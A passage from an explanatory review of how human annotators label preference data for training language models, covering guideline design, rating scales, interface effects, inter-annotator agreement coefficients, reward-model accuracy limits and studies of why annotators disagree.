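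The team fixed the problem by replacing a weaker response to every safe request with one of about 50 stock refusals, then retraining the model. Agreement checks might well have missed the problem, because every individual rating could have been correct. The fault lay in the mix of responses and only became visible after training. A pilot that ends with agreement scores is therefore incomplete. Training a small model on the pilot data is a better test, at least when the developer can afford it.

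### Specifications and constitutions as guidelines

A developer can give its rules to human annotators, a model, or both. Mu and colleagues gave the same policy to both. For the model, they broke the policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A grading model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a formula turned these probabilities into a reward. The researchers had to label only 518 responses themselves to tune the grader's instructions.

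In the human evaluation, the model trained on the corrected annotator data never produced disallowed content, but it wrongly refused about 15% of safe requests. The model trained with the rules avoided disallowed content 97.3% of the time and refused only 3% of safe requests. Changing a rule also takes effect at once, while changing human guidelines may require weeks of new labelling. But the method depends on a capable grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%. The method works better for refusals than for essays, because essay quality is hard to break into simple statements.

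The published principles in *Constitutional AI* are broader. Buyl and colleagues quote an explanation by Anthropic that the model draws one principle each time it compares two responses. This means no principle has priority over the others. If ten principles favour one response, six favour the other, and all are equally likely to be drawn, the first response wins about 63% of the time. Mu and colleagues object that an instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the definition of harm to the model. Coyne describes the result as a mixture, in which designers choose the principles but the model interprets them using views it absorbed in pre-training. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative picks the principles instead.

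A specification or constitution can therefore guide annotators, replace them on some questions, or do both, but wording still matters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested a model annotator with several versions of one instruction, all intended to mean the same thing. Using synonyms made little difference, but rearranging the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other versions.

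### Scores, choices and ties

Developers usually train on comparisons, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many also collect ratings. Ratings can show that both responses are bad, which a comparison cannot. But one annotator's 5 may be another's 4, a difference that disappears when each person compares two responses. The InstructGPT annotators rated each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the outputs together.

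*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses a similar sequence for a search assistant. Annotators first score each response for factual grounding, safety and format, and then compare responses as a whole. The developer can then set a minimum for safety that other qualities can't offset. The screen also shows an analysis of the user's intent, written by the model being trained. This gives annotators useful context, but they may adopt the model's reading of the request instead of forming their own. A control group can reveal such an effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five annotators labelled each of 200 quotes without help, as a baseline for people who saw a model's suggested labels.

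Some scales also record the strength of a preference. The number of points determines whether annotators can record a tie, since a five-point scale has a midpoint and an eight-point scale does not. Anthropic's scale had no tie option, but Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference, which removed many of the close calls.

Instructions about when to mark a tie matter as much as having a tie option. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark ties when two outputs seemed similar in quality. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators compared human and AI tutors on four criteria and could answer "both are equal" only when absolutely necessary. The first five annotators in the results chose that answer 5 times in 600 judgments. Forcing a choice yields more usable comparisons, but some are little better than random.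 If many people judge the same pair, the random choices roughly cancel out, but with one annotator per pair, the reward model learns from each one as if it were a real preference.

Asking annotators to judge each criterion separately reduces the trade-offs hidden in an overall verdict. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, the more complete answer can win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness, and both judgments enter the data. PKU-SafeRLHF also includes overall choices, so Buyl and colleagues could compare them with the separate ones. The ranking of principles implied by the overall choices differed from the helpfulness ranking on 26% of pairs of principles and from the safety ranking on 32%, so the overall choices leaned somewhat towards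 helpfulness.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) goes further, with seven criteria, including clarity and tone, for judging answers to coding questions. Annotators had to ignore correctness and judge which answer better suited a described user. The researchers swapped the order of the two answers in half the assignments, so that a habit of picking the first one would not favour either model. They recorded each annotator's confidence but collected no written reasons. Reasons take time to write and are hard to train on, but they can reveal whether an annotator chose a response for its accuracy or its length. Buyl and colleagues want more datasets to include written reasons.

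### How the screen changes the labels

The best controlled evidence on screen design comes from Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task that involved labelling 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The versions used the same definitions, examples and tweets, and differed only in how the questions were arranged.

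| Arrangement | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

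The fourth arrangement produced a quarter more hate speech labels than the first. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice, looking for something different each time, found less of whatever they looked for second. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as one explanation.

The researchers then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each arrangement. For offensive language, the predictions of the classifier trained on the single-screen labels matched those of the other four less closely (0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the other four matched one another (0.86 to 0.90). It was also slightly less accurate on test labels pooled from all five arrangements.

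These were small classifiers trained on labels for tweets, so the size of the effect may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot responses. Lambert says that the influence of subtle interface changes on those comparisons is not well studied. Hate speech also has no agreed correct answer, so no one can say which of the five sets of labels is right. The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind, and Kern and colleagues suspect that developers use it most often because it takes the fewest clicks.

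## How agreement between annotators is measured

Agreement measures describe how often different annotators give the same item the same label. Developers use them to find unclear guidelines and struggling annotators, and to estimate how noisy a reward model's training data will be. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the number of items two annotators labelled the same way divided by the number they both labelled. If two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of responses and choose the same winner 73 times, their raw agreement is 0.73.

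The percentage of items on which annotators match is hard to compare across tasks, because some matches happen by chance. Two people choosing at random match half of the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Chance matches are also more common when one label is very common. Suppose two annotators who haven't read anything each mark a random 95% of responses as harmless. They match on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the responses. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), a survey of agreement measures for language data, that real annotators who match on 90% of such items have done slightly worse than chance.

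### Coefficients that correct for chance

Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. Most of their coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the annotators' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. Ae can't be observed directly, so each coefficient uses a different assumption about how people would label if they paid no attention to the items.

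Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is for two annotators and unordered labels. It assumes that each annotator would keep using the labels in the same proportions as before:

Ae = sum over labels k of pA(k) × pB(k)

Here pA(k) is the share of items to which annotator A gave label k, and pB(k) is the same for annotator B. In comparisons where each annotator picks the left-hand response half the time, Ae is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.23/0.5, or 0.46.

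Kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense for ratings from 1 to 7. Weighted kappa, also for two annotators, gives each pair of labels a weight w(j,k), which is zero for a match and grows with the distance between the labels:

weighted kappa = 1 − [sum of w(j,k) × o(j,k)] / [sum of w(j,k) × pA(j) × pB(k)]

The term o(j,k) is the share of items that A labelled j and B labelled k, and both sums run over all pairs of labels. A disagreement between 7 and 5 counts twice as much as one between 6 and 5 with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights.

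Fleiss' kappa allows more than two annotators, as long as every item has the same number of labels, n. The agreement on one item is the share of pairs of annotators who match:

agreement on item i = [sum over labels k of n(i,k) × (n(i,k) − 1)] / [n × (n − 1)]

where n(i,k) is the number of annotators who gave item i the label k. If three annotators split two to one, one pair out of three matches, so the item scores 1/3. Ao is the average over all items. For Ae, Fleiss pooled everybody's labels and added up the squares of each label's overall share.

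Pooling matters when annotators have different habits. Artstein and Poesio give the example of an investor who consults an optimistic analyst and a pessimistic one. The two seldom agree, so the advice depends largely on which one the investor asks, but when both recommend buying, the recommendation deserves extra trust. Cohen's kappa treats part of their disagreement as expected and comes out a little higher than a pooled coefficient. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling when most items go to a single annotator and the aim is to find out whether another would have answered the same way. This is the usual situation in preference data. The difference between the two coefficients is generally small and shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

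Krippendorff's alpha, which came out of the systematic coding of texts such as news reports, is the most flexible of these measures. It compares disagreements instead of matches:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and De is the average disagreement between any two labels drawn from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The calculation excludes items with only one label, because there is no other label to compare it with.

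The user of alpha also chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which four people give 12 items values from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 values missing. Alpha is 0.743 if all disagreements count equally, 0.815 if the values are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers and their differences are squared. Alpha is higher in the last two cases because most disagreements are between neighbouring values.

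The choice of agreement measure should depend on how the developer will use the labels. On an eight-point preference scale, a 4 leans slightly towards one response and a 5 slightly towards the other. An ordered version of alpha counts them as near agreement. If the developer then reduces each rating to a choice between the two responses, as early projects did, the reward model receives two opposite labels. The team should therefore measure agreement on the reduced labels too.

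The last coefficient, AC1, replaces kappa's assumption about chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that annotators guess on only some items. With two labels, a guess produces a match about half of the time. He estimates how often someone guesses as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of one of the labels. This is 1 when the labels are evenly balanced and close to 0 when one of them is rare. Multiplying by one half gives

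Ae = 2p(1 − p)

which goes into the same formula as before.

| Measure | Number of annotators | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | No |
| Weighted kappa | Two | No | Yes |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, the same number for every item | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | No, but its variant AC2 does |

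James (2026) gives a longer version of this table in *Counting on Consensus*. When two annotators label everything, alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa. James calls the two mathematically equivalent in this case, which is not quite right because alpha pools the annotators' labels and corrects for small samples.

### Why rare labels make the coefficients diverge

Suppose two annotators judge whether 100 responses are harmful.

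| | B: harmless | B: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **A: harmless** | 90 | 4 |
| **A: harmful** | 4 | 2 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 responses, so raw agreement is 0.92. Each marked 6% of the responses as harmful, so the expected agreement for Cohen's kappa is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), about 0.29. For AC1, the expected agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.113, which gives an AC1 of about 0.91.

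Kappa is low because agreement could exceed chance by only a small amount, and the annotators achieved less than a third of that amount. The 90 harmless matches add almost nothing to kappa, since two people who each marked 94% of responses as harmless at random would produce about 88 such matches. Artstein and Poesio show that when a label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's uses of that label that the other confirms. Here A called six responses harmful and B confirmed two of them, a share of 0.33.

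Gwet considers such low values a defect. In one of his examples, two raters look for a trait in 125 people and match on 118 of them, or 94%. A pooled coefficient is −0.03, while his AC1 is 0.94. He thinks anyone would expect such raters to count as reliable. But rater A said two people lacked the trait and rater B said five others did, so they never agreed that anyone lacked it.

AC1 has the opposite weakness. Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement* that it can be positive even when annotators label independently, as long as both favour the same common label. For example, two annotators who each mark a random 6% of responses as harmful, without reading any, would get an AC1 of about 0.87.

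| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators above | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Two annotators marking 6% as harmful at random | 0.89 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Comparisons with 73% agreement and evenly used labels | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The comparisons have much lower raw agreement than the harm labels but a higher kappa. When both labels are equally common, kappa and AC1 use the same Ae and so give the same value.

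A developer who wants to find harmful responses should therefore pay more attention to the 0.29 than to the other number, which is more tempting to report. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms that people describe on social media, reports kappas as low as 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave every item the dominant label. It attributes this to skewed labels and points to AC1 and raw agreement as signs of strong reliability. Kappa is always zero when one annotator gives every item the same label, and it should be, because such labels cannot show that the annotator can distinguish the categories. The annotator may have been correct every time, but the agreement figures don't establish that.

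The problem grows when annotators can tick any number of labels from a long list, such as categories of harm. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three people marked sentences from news articles for 31 types of bias. On one sentence, the first annotator chose two types that neither of the others chose. Agreement across the 31 boxes was still 89%, because everyone had left most of them empty. Adding irrelevant categories would raise the agreement further. Shared blanks are meaningful if the annotators considered every box, as an aircraft engineer does with an inspection checklist.

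No single number fully describes agreement on a safety label, so a useful report gives raw agreement, one chance-corrected coefficient, how common each label is, and how often a second annotator applies a label when the first one does. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, since otherwise a team can publish the most flattering one.

### The limit on a reward model's accuracy

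Developers often test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the response that an annotator chose. If annotators disagree about the same pair of responses, no model can match all of their choices.

Take one pair of responses and let q be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response, so that q lies between one half and 1. Two annotators drawn at random both choose the popular response with probability q², and both choose the other with probability (1 − q)². They agree with probability

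q² + (1 − q)²

The best possible predictor always picks the more popular response, so it matches a single annotator's label with probability q, the share of annotators who prefer that response. If q is 0.8, two annotators agree 68% of the time and the predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor does better than a second annotator because it never picks the less popular response.

A developer normally knows the average agreement, not the q of each pair. Suppose the average is 73%, about the rate among the screened InstructGPT annotators. If q is the same for every pair, solving the formula for q gives

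ceiling = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 = 0.84

At the other extreme, annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Agreement is 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73, and the best predictor gets the same score because it is right only half the time on the even splits. Every other mixture falls between these two extremes. For example, if annotators are unanimous on 40% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, agreement is again about 73%, but the best predictor scores 80%.

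So a reward model that matches 75% of held-out labels may be close to the best achievable score or nine points below it. Labels from two or three annotators per pair cannot distinguish these cases, because the expected rates of agreement between two annotators and of unanimity among three both depend only on the average of q(1 − q). Four annotators per pair would be enough, since they would split two against two on about 11% of pairs if q were the same for every pair, and on about 20% if annotators in general were either unanimous or evenly divided on each pair.

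The derivation assumes that annotators answer independently, that they are drawn at random from one pool, and that the test labels come from the same pool. If annotators discuss the items, they agree more often than they would working separately, and the formula gives a ceiling that is too high. A model can also exceed the ceiling if it can predict who labelled an item, for instance because one person with unusual tastes labelled all the poetry.

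The limit applies only to tests against single labels. If five annotators voted on every test pair and q were 0.84 for each pair, the best predictor would match about 97% of the majority decisions. On pairs that divide annotators evenly, more votes would not help. James warns against treating an agreement score as an upper bound on what a model can achieve, as do Menzner and Leidner. The calculation supports them, since the agreement rate of 73% is the lowest value the limit can take.

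### Planning the measurement

A developer can measure agreement by having several people label only a random sample of the items. If it wants 10,000 comparisons and sends 1,000 of them to three annotators each, it pays for 12,000 judgments, 20% more than if one person labeled each item.

The shared items should be a random sample of the real work, drawn throughout the project so that it covers every version of the guidelines. Annotators shouldn't know which items are shared. Rotating the combinations of annotators is better than keeping the same two people together, since a fixed pair can share a misreading that nobody else has.

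Artstein and Poesio summarise Krippendorff's stricter requirements for showing that other people could reproduce the labels. At least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, should work independently from finalised written instructions. Close colleagues of the researchers are a poor choice because they may agree through their knowledge of the project's purpose. The InstructGPT team's shared chat room probably improved the labels, but agreement on a case that annotators had discussed there is little evidence that the written guidelines were clear.

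The number of items needed to measure agreement depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, suggest at least 500 items as a rule of thumb, enough to estimate a kappa or alpha of 0.8 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Lower agreement requires more items. With two annotators per comparison and 73% agreement, 500 items give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on raw agreement and 0.08 on kappa. Estimating kappa to within 0.05 would take about 1,200 items.

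Rare labels need even larger samples. In the example with 100 responses, a rough 95% interval for kappa runs from just below zero to about 0.65. If the annotators had both marked two of the disputed responses as harmful, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. One of Krippendorff's rules is that a sample should have enough items for every label to produce at least five matches by chance alone. For a label that each annotator uses 6% of the time, this takes about 1,400 items. A team can save money by adding responses that a classifier has flagged as harmful, but the measured agreement then applies to the enriched sample, not the original data.

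Analysts often compute a confidence interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the items, allowing repeats, recalculate the coefficient, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. But this accounts only for the choice of items. In *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008), Gwet criticises earlier variance formulas for ignoring that the annotators are a sample too. If five people out of a pool of 500 label the shared items, the interval may be narrow while the developer still knows little about the other 495. More annotators, each labelling fewer shared items, represent the pool better.

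An average can hide differences between topics or groups of annotators that matter to the developer. Agreement of 73% could mean 85% on programming questions and 61% on political ones. It could also mean that two equally large groups of annotators agree 80% of the time among themselves and 66% of the time with each other. The developer can detect the second pattern only if members of different groups label the same items and the records identify each annotator's group. Breaking down the results also leaves fewer items in each category. If 500 shared items cover ten topics equally, each topic has 50, and the margin of error on its raw agreement is about 12 points. A developer that cares about a particular topic or group should therefore plan for it before assigning the work.

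### Reporting habits and cut-offs

Few dataset creators interpret their agreement scores carefully. Klie and colleagues examined how quality was managed in 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of the papers that used human annotators, 52% reported some measure of agreement. Slightly more than half of these gave the number with no interpretation. In 27% of cases, the paper described the score with a word such as "high" or "fair", sometimes with little relation to the value, and some creators called scores below 0.3 reasonable. Only 5% compared their result with earlier studies, and none gave a confidence interval.

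When dataset creators measured agreement on only part of their data, the median sample was 200 items, and more than a quarter of these samples had 100 or fewer. About 11% of the papers that measured agreement used only raw agreement. Some papers reported Cohen's kappa although more than two people had labelled each item.

Klie and colleagues think their sample makes the field look better than it is, because it came from leading conferences and leaned towards popular datasets. It covers academic work, so it provides no direct evidence about the preference data that AI developers buy. One researcher coded all the papers, so the study has no agreement figures for its own coding.

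Papers that do interpret their scores often use cut-offs from other fields. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch labelled kappa values of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Krippendorff advised researchers in 1980 to rely on values above 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.8. Jean Carletta repeated this advice in the 1996 paper that made kappa standard in computational linguistics, and many researchers have since aimed for 0.8 or at least 0.67. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff had described the 0.67 boundary as "highly tentative and cautious", and he later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Textbooks still repeat such cut-offs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that values above 0.6 are generally acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong.

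Depending on which of these standards is applied, the comparisons with a kappa of 0.46 are either moderately reliable or unfit for use. Klie and colleagues object that the boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical basis. Artstein and Poesio have found 0.8 a sensible limit in their own work, which gives the boundaries some practical support, but from a different kind of task. In content analysis, conclusions rest directly on the labels, whereas a reward model can learn a general pattern from many noisy labels, as long as the errors are random.

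A fixed pass mark also doesn't account for how common each label is. In the harm example, 92% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.29, below the 0.67 pass mark, but the same agreement would give 0.84 if both labels were equally common. A pass mark also encourages vendors to drop difficult items or dissenting annotators.

Agreement targets make more sense when they are set in advance for the particular task. A developer can have a few experts label a sample and measure their agreement, or use the score under the previous guidelines as a baseline. A kappa of 0.8 would be worryingly low for judging whether a response contains a phone number, but there is no point in requiring it for judging which of two poems is better if experts only reach 0.5.

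### Agreement, validity and the annotators' role

High agreement shows that annotators are consistent, but they can be consistently wrong. If everyone picked the longer response, agreement would be almost perfect, but the labels would not measure quality. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses who share a prejudice. James adds that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Anthropic's annotators, for example, often favoured responses with broken links. Two annotators who don't check the links will agree with each other, and they will start to disagree if only one of them begins checking.

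Shared errors of this kind are worse for a reward model than random ones, because the model can learn a pattern such as favouring confident answers. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from very noisy labels when the disagreements were random, but generalised poorly from much more consistent labels when the disagreements followed a pattern. An agreement score doesn't distinguish patterned errors from random ones.

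To test validity, a developer needs evidence from outside the group of annotators, such as known answers or a careful check by experts, but even that evidence can mislead. TACRED's creators inspected 300 items from their dataset, which covers relations between people and organisations, and estimated that about 6.7% of the labels were wrong. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and found 23.9%, Klie and colleagues report. Chance could explain a difference of about 3 points in a sample of 300, but the gap is about 17 points, so the two teams probably applied different standards of correctness.

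Low agreement isn't always a fault. Coyne considers agreement a suitable check when annotators extend the designers' judgment or give evidence about facts, because then there is a standard on which they should converge. He thinks it is unsuitable when they represent the views of a population or have authority to decide. Training these annotators until they agreed would destroy the information about the population's views that the developer had paid for, or override the decisions it had asked them to make.

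When annotators represent a population, the developer needs to know whether another sample from that population would divide in roughly the same way. In the earlier example, three out of ten annotators found a joke about a colleague turning 60 demeaning. Even if those ten were a random sample, the true share in the population could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. If 30 out of 100 had found it demeaning, the range would be 21% to 40%. Annotators disagree just as much in the larger sample, but it gives the developer a fairly good estimate of how divided the population is.

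## How much annotators agree, and why they disagree

When two people compare the same pair of model responses, they usually prefer the same one about 60 to 80% of the time. Early figures come from the InstructGPT and Anthropic projects of 2022, and several later projects have added more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual answers behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been released with only merged labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had graduate students relabel some of Anthropic's data. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had three doctoral students check 300 comparisons in Chinese that language models had labelled. Two smaller checks come from *PanicToCalm* (2025), about a counselling chatbot for panic attacks, and *Memory-Aware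 Reward Modeling* (2026), about assistants that remember facts about their users.

| Task | Annotators | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: rank responses | Screened contractors | Raw agreement | 72.6% |
| Anthropic, 2022: choose between two responses | Researchers against crowd workers | Raw agreement | About 63% |
| HelpSteer2: score two responses from 1 to 5 | Three to five per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
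| MultiPref: choose a response or a tie | Four per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: choose a response or neither | Two students per pair | Raw agreement; weighted kappa | 59%; 0.40 |
| Jin and colleagues: choose a response or a tie | Three doctoral students | Raw agreement | 76.7–80.0% |
| *PanicToCalm*: choose the better counselling response | Three experts | Gwet's AC2 | 0.415 |
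| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*: choose between answers to one's own questions | The same ten people, three days apart | Raw agreement | 68.0% |

Percentages and chance-corrected coefficients should not be ranked together, and neither should different coefficients. Even comparing the two kappas for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref requires care, because Zhang and colleagues included HelpSteer2 pairs that the public release leaves out for high disagreement. Agreement in the released data is therefore probably higher than 0.389. The *PanicToCalm* figure is based on 50 pairs and has a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.62. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement between researchers and crowd workers, and the 68% in the last row is people's agreement with themselves.

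The gap between 59% and almost 80% is harder to explain, because both projects used graduate students and allowed ties. But Jin and colleagues drew responses from 65 models of very different sizes, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Dsouza and Kovatchev used Anthropic's 2022 pairs and kept the instructions general so that students would apply their own ideas of quality, and this tends to lower agreement.

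### What divides annotators

In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that each annotator preferred the response they scored higher. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had marked only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. One dissenter can be enough to make a pair diverge, so these shares grow with the number of annotators and are not agreement rates.

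The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one response describes itself, the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Is a gold or silver necklace the better gift? 356 words against 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two regional styles of hot pot: a numbered list against sections with headings | 20% | 32% |
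| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, pitched at different readers | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet: one response rejects the idea, the other lists some | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled sum: one response calls it impossible to evaluate, the other guesses the meaning | 4% | 4% |
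| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government: one response refuses, the other helps | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Why are Latinos privileged? Both responses object to the premise, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An algorithm in number theory: one response offers a method for finding primes instead | 14% | 24% |

A disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Length was the most common cause in both datasets, and errors contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes.

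Their method only partly supports this. They inferred the causes by reading the responses and did not ask the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible cause for a disagreement even if one annotator clicked carelessly. A count of how often the pairs that people agreed on also differ in length would have helped. The three researchers who coded the causes also had trouble agreeing, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

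Taste should also be fairly stable. If two people disagree because one likes short answers and the other likes long ones, they should disagree the same way when they see the pair again.

### The item, the annotator or the question

Dsouza and Kovatchev came close to running that test. They took 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and had 33 students label them, two students to an item. Each student labeled their items in two formats. In one, they rated each response alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses together, chose one or neither, and, if they chose one, marked whether it was a little or much better. They did the two formats at different times, with the items in a new order.

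The students agreed about as much on ratings as on comparisons, although developers often prefer comparisons because they expect people to agree more on them. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, two students matched 54% of the time, against 59% for direct comparisons, and the kappas were 0.38 and 0.40 respectively. If a tie counts as compatible with either choice, the figures are 86% for ratings and 81% for comparisons.

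More surprisingly, a student's preferences in the two formats matched only 60% of the time. That is barely more often than two different students agreed within a single format, although the kappa was somewhat higher, at 0.50.

Few items were difficult in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when the two students' scores were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25. Unrelated sets of this size would overlap by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so some items are harder than others. But they conclude that the format matters more than the item.

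The design doesn't fully support that conclusion. The same two students labelled an item both times, so a stable difference of opinion should have shown up twice, but disagreements usually appeared only once. Either the format changed what the students were judging, or their answers vary from one day to the next. Having some students repeat the task in the same format would have distinguished these explanations.

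In the same study, dropping the ambiguous items raised the weighted kappa for comparisons, including their strength, from 0.43 to 0.72. The researchers describe the remaining data as high quality, but removing the worst disagreements always raises agreement.

### Whether annotators agree with themselves

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Ten of these people returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68%). They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) but only 17 of 29 slight ones (59%).

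The sample is small, with a margin of error of at least 11 points. Still, differences in taste between people can't explain these changes, because each person was judging answers to their own questions. Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would match their own earlier choice 68% of the time. So when two annotators disagree on a pair, each of them may be inconsistent. This inconsistency might also explain much of what Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute to the format, since 68% is not far above their 60%.

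*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring annotators by having them label the same item twice and basing part of their pay on how often their answers match. In its theoretical analysis, this can work better than comparing annotators with experts, provided conscientious annotators seldom change their minds. But the scheme would also reward annotators who give the same wrong answer twice.

### Answers without a preference behind them

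In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say they think many of the answers developers collect do not express a preference at all. They start from survey research by Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave close to random answers. Respondents without an opinion still answer, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

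Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view, and the developer should exclude it or give it less weight. An annotator forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can reverse it. Such a preference carries some information, but the developer needs to ask a better question. A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention, and the developer should fix the task or screen the annotators. Only a genuine preference is a sound basis for training, and it makes sense to treat disagreement between people as a difference in values only when their preferences are genuine.

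The researchers looked for these types in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

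They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person's scores for the same model's identical responses to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's words.

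The headline counts overstate the problem. In 71 of the 136 PRISM cases, the two responses were not identical, so people could reasonably score them differently. An appendix reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%, at the same similarity threshold, but doesn't explain why this differs so much from 136 out of 683.

The PluriHarms count has a similar fault. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers expected one prompt to get a higher harm rating in four of these pairs, which account for 392 observations. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations are people correctly giving the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score.

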